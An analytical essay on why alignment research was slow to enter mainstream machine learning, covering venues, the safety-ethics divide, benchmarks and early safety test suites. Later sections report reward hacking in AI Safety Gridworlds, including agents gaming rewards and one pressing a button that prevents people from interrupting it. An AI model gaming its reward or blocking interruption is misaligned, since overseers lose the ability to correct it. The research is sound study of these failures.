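Authors learn what reviewers want partly by reading successful papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and five colleagues, examines the justifications given in such papers. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the values expressed, drawing on 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Two people independently labelled 40 per cent of the papers and agreed substantially more often than chance, according to Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues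 (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, cite the study as evidence that machine learning favours technical and quantitative optimisation over effects on society.

This is only indirect evidence that researchers valued measurable improvement. Birhane's team chose highly cited papers, so the study leaves out work that reviewers rejected.

A good objection to this whole account is that theorists publish at NeurIPS without topping a leaderboard. The 2014 instructions told reviewers to judge originality as well as quality, clarity and significance, and allowed authors to support their claims with theoretical analysis instead of experiments. Some critics of the big conferences even complain that reviewers reward theory and complicated methods too much. If so, the mathematical agenda of Soares and Fallenstein should have had a fair chance, and the lack of a benchmark can't be the full explanation.

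But reviewers of theory papers have an agreed standard too, since they can check a proof and usually recognise the question that the theorem answers. The diamond problem had no agreed mathematical statement, so a reviewer could accept a proof about one version of it and still doubt that it was the right version. Reviewers probably also find it easier to credit a new method for a familiar problem than a new problem. They therefore need some accepted way to tell whether a paper has succeeded, but it doesn't have to be a benchmark, although that is the most common one in machine learning.

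### A community with its own venues

Many people who worked on alignment didn't need to publish at machine-learning conferences. They posted on internet forums such as LessWrong and, later, the Alignment Forum, where readers could comment but there was no peer review. Their money came largely from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They also developed their own vocabulary, including "instrumental convergence", the term that only a fifth of Field's experts recognised. They could make a career in alignment without getting a paper into NeurIPS, but university hiring committees would give little weight to most of what they wrote.

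Outsiders have criticised this arrangement as insular. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues, and Gebru and Torres, as arguing that close ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically homogeneous and shut out people outside the group. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a moral priority, and rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason more carefully.

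This kind of criticism gives outsiders a reason to discount agreement within the community. People who found the arguments weak were less likely to learn the vocabulary, join the forums or apply for the money, so the people who stayed would tend to agree with each other whether or not they were right. But the criticism doesn't show that the arguments are wrong, since the strength of Bostrom's point about shutdown, for example, doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

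Alignment researchers had reasons to post their work on forums instead of submitting it to journals and conferences. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for the field, argue that traditional journals are slow, conservative and often run by people who don't know the alignment literature. They also argue that machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in capability, rely on rushed and poorly motivated reviewers, and often don't support work that goes beyond conventional computer science. A forum post can reach the right readers on the day its author finishes it, which matters a lot to someone who thinks powerful AI may be only years away.

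They also admit that while a few popular forum posts get close scrutiny, most get no deep expert review. The conference experiments offer support to both sides. If half the accepted papers would change with a different committee, a researcher loses little information by ignoring the verdict on a good paper. However, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out strong ones. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with lower scores tended to get fewer citations, though the correlation was only 0.22. The forums were worst at filtering out weak work, so the insiders' case seems stronger on speed and on reviewers' unfamiliarity with the subject than on quality control.

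### The distance from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics might have seemed natural recruits, because they already worried about harm from AI and knew how to publish at academic conferences. Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a language model, to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

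Of the collaborations Roytburg and Miller counted, 83.1 per cent joined two people on the same side, safety or ethics. On their figures, random pairing would have produced only about 50 per cent, so the separation is real, but it is probably smaller than it looks. Their separate rates for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) are consistent with the overall rate only if everyone they counted belonged to just one side. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had papers that matched terms from both lists. The calculation seems to have either left these people out, which would exaggerate the divide, or put each of them on one side.

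Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would appear in any network with a few very prolific authors. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. This gap is modest, but it is a better sign of distance between the fields.

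The study is limited evidence about the slow uptake of alignment because it starts in 2020 and leaves out forums and preprints, so it misses the early years and the people who never submitted to a conference. Researchers also tend to write with others who work on the same topic, so vision and robotics researchers might look just as separate without any disagreement between them.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments in the quarrel between the ethics and alignment communities. Ethics researchers say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised people. Critics of ethics research reply, from an engineering perspective, that a call for justice or inclusion is hard to turn into something a developer can implement. Machine-learning researchers made a similar complaint about alignment. Both communities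 were asking for a property that nobody knew how to specify, though ethics researchers could point to systems already in use that were treating people unfairly.

Bo and colleagues found related divisions in 2026, when they surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers valued studies of human participants less than colleagues from other backgrounds did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Many respondents described tensions with their mentors or institutions over this kind of work, so career pressure was still influencing which methods people used. The team recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two communities together, so researchers who avoid such meetings may be further apart.

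### Attempts to close the gap

The first attempts to make room for safety research were workshops at existing conferences, like the one at ICLR in 2019. These let safety researchers meet and present work, but did little for students who needed main-conference papers. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and workshops that would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. They praise IASEAI as a start, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

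Governments have tried offering money. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, offers researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists well-known academics among the project's advisers, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. A grant like this helps a professor hire students for alignment work, but the students will still need somewhere to publish it.

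The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, depending on the paper's length and the review's quality and speed. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $600 for a standard report on a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks. An excellent report delivered within two weeks would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which would give readers much more information than acceptance alone.

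The journal's rules almost reverse the incentives of the big conferences. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, an impossibility result or a precise conceptual argument. They will normally reject without review any paper that mainly presents a benchmark. They also welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise a problem, if the authors can explain the failure. These rules would suit work in the tradition of Soares and Fallenstein, but much of today's experimental safety research would have to be published elsewhere.

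By September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, which should help its standing outside the alignment community. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for its first year, so the journal does little yet to reduce the field's dependence on its own donors.

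The journal also has a drawback for students. Authors can't publish the same work at a conference afterwards, although they can submit a greatly expanded version of an earlier conference paper to the journal. Hiring committees in the field count conference papers, so a student with one strong result might reasonably choose NeurIPS. The journal will change that choice only if employers come to value it, and it doesn't yet have a record for them to judge.

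Even with better venues, researchers would still have to settle what counts as good evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) argues that alignment needs stricter rules than ordinary machine learning. A vision researcher can report 99.9 per cent accuracy, but an alignment researcher has to care about the other 0.1 per cent because one of those failures might be catastrophic. The system might also behave well only because it is being tested. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring guide for conferences, funders and laboratories. The paper also proposes levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full.

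In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten current alignment papers. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie alone classified the papers. Other teams usually can't replicate a result until the paper is out, so the lack of replications is less surprising than it sounds. Authors could arrange an outside audit before publishing, but the pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether alignment researchers do this less often than others.

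The proposal also conflicts with career incentives, because independent checks take time and a student who arranges them for every paper will finish fewer papers than one who doesn't. Navaie recognises that early adopters of the code would be at a disadvantage, and looks to institutions to help them overcome it.

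## How a benchmark draws researchers to a problem

Speech recognition in the 1960s had a similar problem to alignment in 2014. Researchers could argue for an approach but had no agreed way to show that it worked. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained that people in the field built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman recalls in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, that most American companies and universities then left the field or kept to very small problems, such as recognising single words from a short list. A committee under Pierce had already persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop funding machine translation.

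Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition. His group answered this complaint by keeping the training and test material fixed and having a program score every algorithm by the same rule. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and made research groups compete this way. Researchers now call the arrangement the common task framework.

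At first DARPA seems to have wanted mainly to convince sceptics like Pierce, and many researchers grumbled that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method worked well enough for DARPA to extend it to translation, summarisation and other language problems. Liberman credits it with letting a great many small improvements build up over decades, so that speech recognition and translation became usable without any major breakthrough.

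Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to a wider crisis. AI researchers had spent decades on rival theories of intelligence, funders had lost patience, and the US government pushed the field towards tasks with measurable progress. Researchers kept choosing such tasks even when no funder required it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls beating the best existing score the "iron rule" of machine learning.

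### What the shared data, the score and the hidden test are for

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists the parts of the framework: a public training set in which every example comes with the right answer, competitors who try to work out a rule for predicting the answers, and a referee who scores the rules on test examples the competitors have never seen.

A newcomer benefits most from the shared data. Someone who wanted to work on speech recognition in 1975 had to record and transcribe a lot of speech and decide what would count as success. Under Wayne's programme, DARPA had already done both. The newcomer also didn't need a famous supervisor to be taken seriously, because the referee scored every entry by the same rule.

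A benchmark score makes a paper easier to review. The reviewer of a speech recognition paper could trust that whoever set the task had chosen a sensible problem, and just check whether the error rate had fallen.

Funders usually can't follow the technical arguments, but they can read a graph of falling error rates. Liberman thinks this may have been the most important advantage, because it justified steady funding for decades before there was a product people wanted to buy.

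All of this depends on keeping the test data hidden from researchers. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls self-reported results a flawed premise. If researchers train the same method several times, its errors on the training data may be similar each time while its errors on the test data vary a lot. An author who can see the test data can then report whichever run happened to do best on it.

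Machine-learning researchers have mostly ignored this advice. They put their test sets online and let anyone run a model on them as often as they like. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual rules of statistics they shouldn't have worked.

### ImageNet before and after 2012

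ImageNet is the usual example of how well benchmarks can draw researchers to a problem. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran a yearly competition in which teams trained systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The systems then classified test photographs whose labels the organisers had withheld. The main score was the error rate when a system had five guesses per photograph.

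| Year | Error rate of the winning entry |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

The early winners used hand-designed features, such as descriptions of edges and textures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, which learned its own features. Its error rate on the photographs was 15.3 per cent, or 16.4 per cent without extra training images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best entry from any other team.

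Neural networks were unfashionable at the time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that researchers had turned to a rival method, the support vector machine, in the late 1990s because it did better on the benchmarks of the day. Hinton had defended neural networks for decades without persuading most of the field. After 2012, vision researchers could still doubt his theories, but they had to explain an 11-point gap on a test that everyone already used. Within a few years, nearly all the serious entries were neural networks.

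It is hard to say how much of this was due to the score. ImageNet also supplied far more training data than earlier collections, and graphics processors had just become fast enough to train a large network on it. The result required both, but it would probably have taken longer to convince people without a shared test, since each laboratory would have had to try the method on its own pictures.

CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships, also gave researchers a cheaper way to take part. The Max Planck essay cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that used it. Researchers tried designs on CIFAR-10 and took the promising ones to ImageNet. They later found that popular models rank in much the same order on both, and that the ImageNet order largely holds on other datasets too, although the accuracies do not. A student who improved a method on CIFAR-10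 therefore had some reason to think the improvement would hold elsewhere.

According to the same essay, rankings of today's language models are less stable. One model may beat another just because it trained on more material like the test, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text each model trained on. Many benchmarks also combine scores from dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the list can change the order of the strongest ones.

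### What makes a benchmark attractive

Many benchmarks attract no researchers, and the ones that do attract some tend to be scored automatically. This helps because a program can mark 10,000 answers in minutes, so a student can test an idea and drop it the same day if it fails. Human judges cost money, take longer and disagree with each other, and a university may require ethical approval before a study can use them.

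Low compute requirements matter because few doctoral students have access to a large cluster. Even when a student can run a benchmark, if scores rise mainly with model size, a student with a clever idea will lose to a company with more processors. Vision attracted academics for so long partly because ideas could still improve the results.

A benchmark has to be easy enough for existing methods to make some progress on it. If they all score close to zero, a student can't tell whether a new idea is slightly better than the old ones or equally useless. The benchmark also has to leave room for improvement. In 2011 the best ImageNet system was wrong about a quarter of the time, which left years of work. A student who started on the same competition in 2017 could reduce the error by two points at most. Benchmarks now run out of room quickly, and Lotfi and colleagues judge that the leading AI benchmarks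 were largely saturated by mid-2026.

The task also has to resemble the real problem closely enough for people to care about the result. Engineers test racing bicycles in wind tunnels because air flows around them there much as it does on the road. An obedience benchmark in which an agent moves around a 25-square grid is cheap to run and easy to score, but a researcher may reasonably doubt that it has much to do with a system that runs a company. Making the task more realistic usually makes it more expensive and harder to score, so designers have to balance realism against cost and ease of scoring.

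Even a benchmark with all these properties may not persuade anyone that the problem matters. It probably helps most when a group of researchers already talks about a problem and has anecdotes about it but hasn't stated it clearly. Vision researchers, for example, wanted to classify pictures long before ImageNet. If so, a benchmark can turn existing interest into papers but is a poor way to create it.

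### How small a gain a benchmark can detect

Most papers report gains of a point or two, and whether such a gain means anything depends on the size of the test. A score is an estimate of how a method would do on all items of the same kind. If the method gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of which items are in the test, is

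√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a method that gets 70 per cent right on 1,000 items, this is about 1.4 percentage points.

When a researcher compares two methods, both scores depend partly on luck. If the methods' errors are independent and both score around 70 per cent on *n* test examples, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/*n*), or √(0.42/*n*). By convention, a difference is significant at the 95 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a one-point difference to be significant, 1.96 × √(0.42/*n*) must be at most 0.01, so *n* must be at least about 16,000.

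Even with 16,000 items, a method that really is one point better would pass this test only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below one point by chance as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement requires about 33,000 items.

Fortunately, two systems' errors are rarely independent. Two vision systems will both recognise an ordinary photograph of a dog and both fail on a blurred one, so neither photograph helps to show which system is better. If the researcher compares the systems item by item on the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. The share of these items then replaces 0.42 in the formula, apart from a tiny correction. If that share is 10 per cent, about 3,800 items are enough to detect a one-point difference between the systems.

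ImageNet was large enough to show reliably which of two methods was better. Its 2012 test set had 100,000 photographs, and the gap between the first two teams was about 60 standard errors. Benchmarks for language models can be as small as 1,000 items. At that size, two methods with independent errors must differ by about four points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Even if the methods disagree on only 10 per cent of items, they must differ by two points, so a student who reports a one-point gain may not have improved anything.

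Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a student tries 20 changes, none of which helps, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of beating the baseline by a significant margin through luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks like a real improvement is about 40 per cent. The student may then publish that one in good faith. A hidden test that allows few attempts would catch most such mistakes, which is another reason to want a referee.

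### The case for copying this in safety

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside argued that safety researchers should work in the same way, an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They thought the machine-learning community had an unusually good record of solving technical problems, despite its unreliable peer review, and that much of safety consisted of such problems. Once someone defines a goal that researchers can test, that current methods can make progress on, and that brings some reward, the field usually advances. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore thought the first step on any new problem was to define a good metric.

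Nobody can measure directly whether a future system will be safe, so they wanted researchers to break the long-term goal into smaller, similar problems that people can work on now. Their list included honesty, detecting unusual inputs and getting models to express the right degree of uncertainty. They had little hope for the older mathematical approach, because deep learning is hard to describe neatly in mathematics. They pointed out that many very able people had treated computer vision as applied mathematics for years without solving it.

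Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that a benchmark lasts longer than a method. New techniques regularly make old ones useless, as happened to much of computer vision after 2012. Someone who worried about AI in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a safety technique that would still work in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained students who had become professors by then.

They also asked researchers to measure a system's general ability as well as its safety, and to show that the safety score rose without a matching rise in ability, a condition that ordinary machine learning doesn't have. Without it, a large new community of safety researchers might mostly make AI more powerful.

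Hendrycks and Woodside's argument is weakest where it relies on the track record. People remember the problems that machine learning solved, and most of those had a good score. Lotfi and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht, who compares the field to a giant genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. If he is right, the record shows that the field does well on problems that suit it, but gives little evidence about whether alignment is one of them. Hendrycks and Woodside's own review of past progress also showed that adversarial robustness had improved only slowly, even though it had a standard score.

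Isabella Duan made a related argument about careers. She argued that most researchers compete on established benchmarks because that brings prestige, and that they have little reason to invent new ones. Building a benchmark is risky for a junior researcher, since a few become famous and the rest get hardly any citations. But once a safety benchmark is established, researchers can work to improve their scores on it for ordinary professional reasons, whatever they think about extinction. This would suit people like the four interviewees in Gates's study who were interested in alignment but didn't accept the argument for it.

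Duan thought this mattered especially in China. Chinese researchers already competed on the same benchmarks as everyone else, and a technical competition gave them a way into safety research that did not depend on Western forums or agreement between governments. The argument is plausible, but she had no figures showing that a safety benchmark had drawn Chinese researchers in.

She also expected AI companies to produce too few good safety benchmarks on their own. A company that cares about its reputation has little reason to publish a test that makes its models look bad. Cost was a smaller obstacle. She estimated, very roughly, that two or three researchers could build a modern benchmark in under a year for about $30,000, though one that needed legal or medical experts would cost more.

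Duan admitted that a bad safety benchmark could do harm, for example if a model learned to deceive people while scoring well on a test of truthfulness. She still thought bad benchmarks were probably better than none, because critics would find their faults and the competition would bring in people and money. This is the most doubtful step in her argument. Critics are likely to find the faults of a widely used test eventually, but before then a company might release a dangerous model because it scored well.

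### Prizes, a conference track and an industry standard

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, offered up to $500,000 in prizes for safety benchmark ideas. It later ran SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes. The winners in 2025 included Cybench, which tests whether AI agents can solve hacking exercises, and AgentDojo, which tests whether they can ignore malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

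A student can invent a defence, test it on AgentDojo and publish the improvement, just as with ImageNet. But a higher score on Cybench means a model is better at hacking, so raising the score is not safety research. Developers have used Cybench to report how dangerous their new models might be, which is useful but does not give many people a problem to work on.

NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021, before Hendrycks and Woodside made their case. The track covers all of machine learning, but it partly solves the career problem that Duan described, because someone who spends a year building a safety test can now get a NeurIPS paper for it. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) notes that one of the track's first awards went to Bernard Koch and three colleagues for a study of how research communities concentrate on particular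 datasets. Koch, a sociologist, later wrote with Peterson about the drawbacks of benchmarking.

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for speed tests of AI hardware, released a trial version of a safety benchmark in April 2024 and a full version, AILuminate, that December. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts private, as the common task framework requires, and gives each system one of five grades from poor to excellent. In 2025 it added a test of how well systems resist users' attempts to trick them. These tests seem designed more for companies choosing a product than for researchers looking for a problem, since a student's small improvements may not change a system's grade.

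A safety benchmark can also attract few users. Duan says that SafeLife, an early test for agents trained by trial and reward, received few submissions and had little influence, even though the Partnership on AI, a well-known non-profit, had given it a public leaderboard.

### Whether benchmarks narrow a field

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking made AI research much more productive, but they think it also discouraged work that didn't raise a score. Scientists in most fields judge a claim by many values at once, such as accuracy, simplicity and how well it explains things, but a benchmark usually measures only accuracy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes them as writing that, for scientists who need top scores to publish, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods".

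In their account this led to a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Large networks did best on accuracy, and they were harder to judge in any other way because nobody could see how they worked. If this is right, alignment researchers have particular reason to worry, because the opacity of these networks is one of the problems they most want to fix.

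Lotfi and colleagues worry that benchmarks fail to reward ideas that become useful only later. Neural networks survived being overtaken by support vector machines because a few people kept working on them. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Nobody could have designed a benchmark at the time that rewarded the thesis for its later use in AI.

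Lotfi and colleagues agree that benchmark-driven research has produced nearly everything people now admire in AI, but argue that it relied on ideas that others had kept working on without good scores. They concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make, and compare the situation to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential. They also point to evidence that AI research has become less varied, though they don't blame benchmarks alone.

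Some of their history also supports the other side. Neural networks returned to favour because they won on ImageNet, and Jelinek's statistical methods overcame a hostile consensus in linguistics because people could compare the results. A shared score can delay an unfashionable idea while it performs badly, then help it win quickly once it performs well. Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NIPS, but NIPS accepted it.

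They also argue that whether a system is aligned, safe or interpretable depends on standards that people have to work out by discussion and still dispute. Whether a photograph contains a bird, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is judging. Researchers learned over decades that better scores on tests of ability meant better systems, but nobody has yet shown this for safety scores.

This seems right about some of alignment but too strong about the rest. People disagree about whose interests a system should serve. But a circuit that relies on radio signals from nearby computers is clearly a bad oscillator, and an experimenter could have tested for that by switching those computers off. A benchmark can at least test whether a system does what its designers wanted when they agree on what that is.

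Neither group of critics wants to abolish benchmarks. *Position* proposes that conferences rank papers separately by different standards, such as novelty and performance, and accept the best from each list. In the engineering sciences, *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) suggests a milder change, giving each method separate scores for abilities such as coping with noise or with little data, so that a method can be worth publishing without having the best average. Separate rankings would do more to help the student whose alignment problem has no agreed score, provided reviewers could agree on what counts as novel.

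## Attempts to restate alignment as machine-learning tasks

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of five safety problems that they considered ready for experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor system design. Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence but set it aside, because they thought discussions of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot.

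| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office |

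The first three problems, side effects, reward hacking and oversight, restate worries from the alignment literature. Roytburg and Miller link side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive systems, and oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a broader form of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and one of their examples is the oscillator that turned out to be a radio. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a large machine-learning literature, and they also match the older worry that testing isn't enough, since a system can do lasting damage while it learns or encounter something new after release.

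The restatement gave researchers something to try. If a designer penalised the robot for any difference between the office now and the office at the start, the robot would also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box could cause harm if it suddenly did nothing. Both versions also need a measure of difference, and depending on the measure, a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change at all. These are hard questions, but a student could program each version and watch what happens. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with an agent that has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them, with the vases rearranged each time.

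### A visible reward and a hidden score

The AI company DeepMind released a set of such environments the following year. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues pointed to what ImageNet had done for vision and said that safety had no comparable set of tests. They built nine worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some came from *Concrete Problems*, and others tested older concerns, such as whether an agent lets people switch it off. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight and interpretability because these were harder to represent on a grid.

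Each world has two scores. The agent receives the reward, *R*, after every move and learns from it. The performance score, *R\**, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted. In some worlds the two scores are identical, and the difficulty is earning the reward, for example when a lake of lava has moved since training. Leike and colleagues call these robustness problems. In a specification problem, *R* and *R\** differ, and the difference represents a mistake in the designer's instructions.

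In one specification problem, a box blocks the agent's path to its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. It can push the box but not pull it. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for this. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so the agent could still push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports the totals for both routes, and the total for an agent that stands still until time runs out follows from the rules.

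| Behaviour | Steps | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Pushes the box sideways | 7 | 43 | 43 |
| Stands still | 100 | −100 | −100 |

An agent that learns only from the reward will choose the corner, which gains it two points of reward but lowers its hidden score by eight. More training only makes it choose the corner more reliably. The last row shows that the hidden score measures useful work as well as safety, because the agent that does nothing is harmless but scores lowest.

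Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both put the box in the corner, and both crossed a forbidden tile when no supervisor was there to punish them. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one scoring tile instead of completing laps. In a garden where they earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, they learned to stand under a bucket that made all the plants look watered. A2C also learned to press a button that stopped people from interrupting it, while Rainbow, after a small change to its code, ignored the button. When the lava had moved by one cell, both agents did badly, sometimes running into it.

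The agents were judged on a score they could not observe, which may seem unfair. Leike and colleagues agreed that the algorithms could not handle such problems, but argued that real-world designers also leave things out of their instructions. An agent could allow for this by preferring actions it can undo, or by asking people for feedback. The researchers also thought specification problems deserved priority. Making an agent more robust usually earns it more reward, so researchers will tend to work on robustness anyway, but an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

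The hidden score was an imperfect measure of progress because its rules were in the published code. A student could penalise the agent for putting boxes in corners and get a perfect result. Leike and colleagues said this would not count as progress, because they wanted methods that also work elsewhere. A reviewer therefore still had to judge whether a method was general, whatever its score.

### Safety Gym

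In 2019 Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym, which looked much more like an ordinary benchmark. As *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, simulated robots called Point, Car and Doggo have to reach a goal while staying out of unsafe areas. The robot earns reward for the task and runs up a separate cost when it does something unsafe. A method has to find behaviour that

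maximises the expected reward, subject to: expected cost ≤ *d*.

Researchers usually set the limit *d* at 25. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set it at zero. The paper compared a new method with five existing ones on tasks in which a robot pushes a box, then tried the new method on a real robot.

A student could work on Safety Gym in the usual way, with baselines to beat and a score that reviewers understood. But Ray and colleagues had removed the hardest part of the gridworlds by specifying in advance everything that counts as unsafe and letting the agent learn from the cost. This is useful for a robot that must not hit people, but it doesn't help when the designer forgets to specify a harm, such as breaking a vase.

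### Why few researchers used them

Safety Gym did find users within its own subfield. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey, calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. It describes the gridworlds as a testing ground for tabular algorithms, simple methods that store a separate entry for every situation. These are specialists' impressions, not based on a count of papers. Still, neither suite did for safety what CIFAR-10 did for vision. In 2019, two years after the gridworlds came out, the three big conferences still had hardly any safety papers.

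Side effects remained a neglected topic. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave unintended consequences their highest rating for neglect, meaning that few related papers appeared consistently at leading conferences. They also gave it their lowest rating for tractability, reserved for problems held back by unclear concepts or the limits of current systems. These ratings are their own judgement, but they suggest that being able to score side effects had not made the problem easy to work on.

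One possible reason is that the gridworlds were toys with no known link to larger tasks. CIFAR-10 was a toy too, but its results usually carried over to ImageNet, so the small size of the grids was probably the lesser problem. Researchers had no comparable reason to think that an agent that kept a box out of a corner would be careful anywhere else.

Another explanation for the slow uptake is that the suites belonged to reinforcement learning, a much smaller subfield than vision that later lost ground to language models. Hendrycks made a similar point in the Alignment Newsletter, noting that most machine-learning researchers work on deep learning for things like text and images and don't use the equations of reinforcement learning. He thought many safety problems were easier to study outside gridworlds and simulated robots. The subfield's decline may explain why interest didn't pick up later,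 but it can't explain the slow start, because the gridworlds appeared in 2017, before language models dominated the field and soon after a system trained with reinforcement learning had beaten a champion at Go.

The suites also described problems that hardly anyone had. Amodei and colleagues admitted that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, reward hacking might not occur, or engineers could correct it without much harm. But robotics laboratories already wanted robots that didn't crash into things, which fits Safety Gym's greater popularity. The lack of practical need seems to me the best of the usual explanations, but Safety Gym was also less simplified and had a clearer score, so comparing the two suites can't show which difference mattered most.

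### Leaving existential risk out

*Unsolved Problems* was a second attempt to give the field a list, five years after the first. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the work into four areas:

- Robustness is about withstanding attacks and rare events.
- Monitoring is about detecting misuse, false statements and hidden abilities.
- Alignment is about giving systems goals that reflect human values, which are hard to specify.
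- Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, for example by defending computers against hackers or helping leaders make better decisions.

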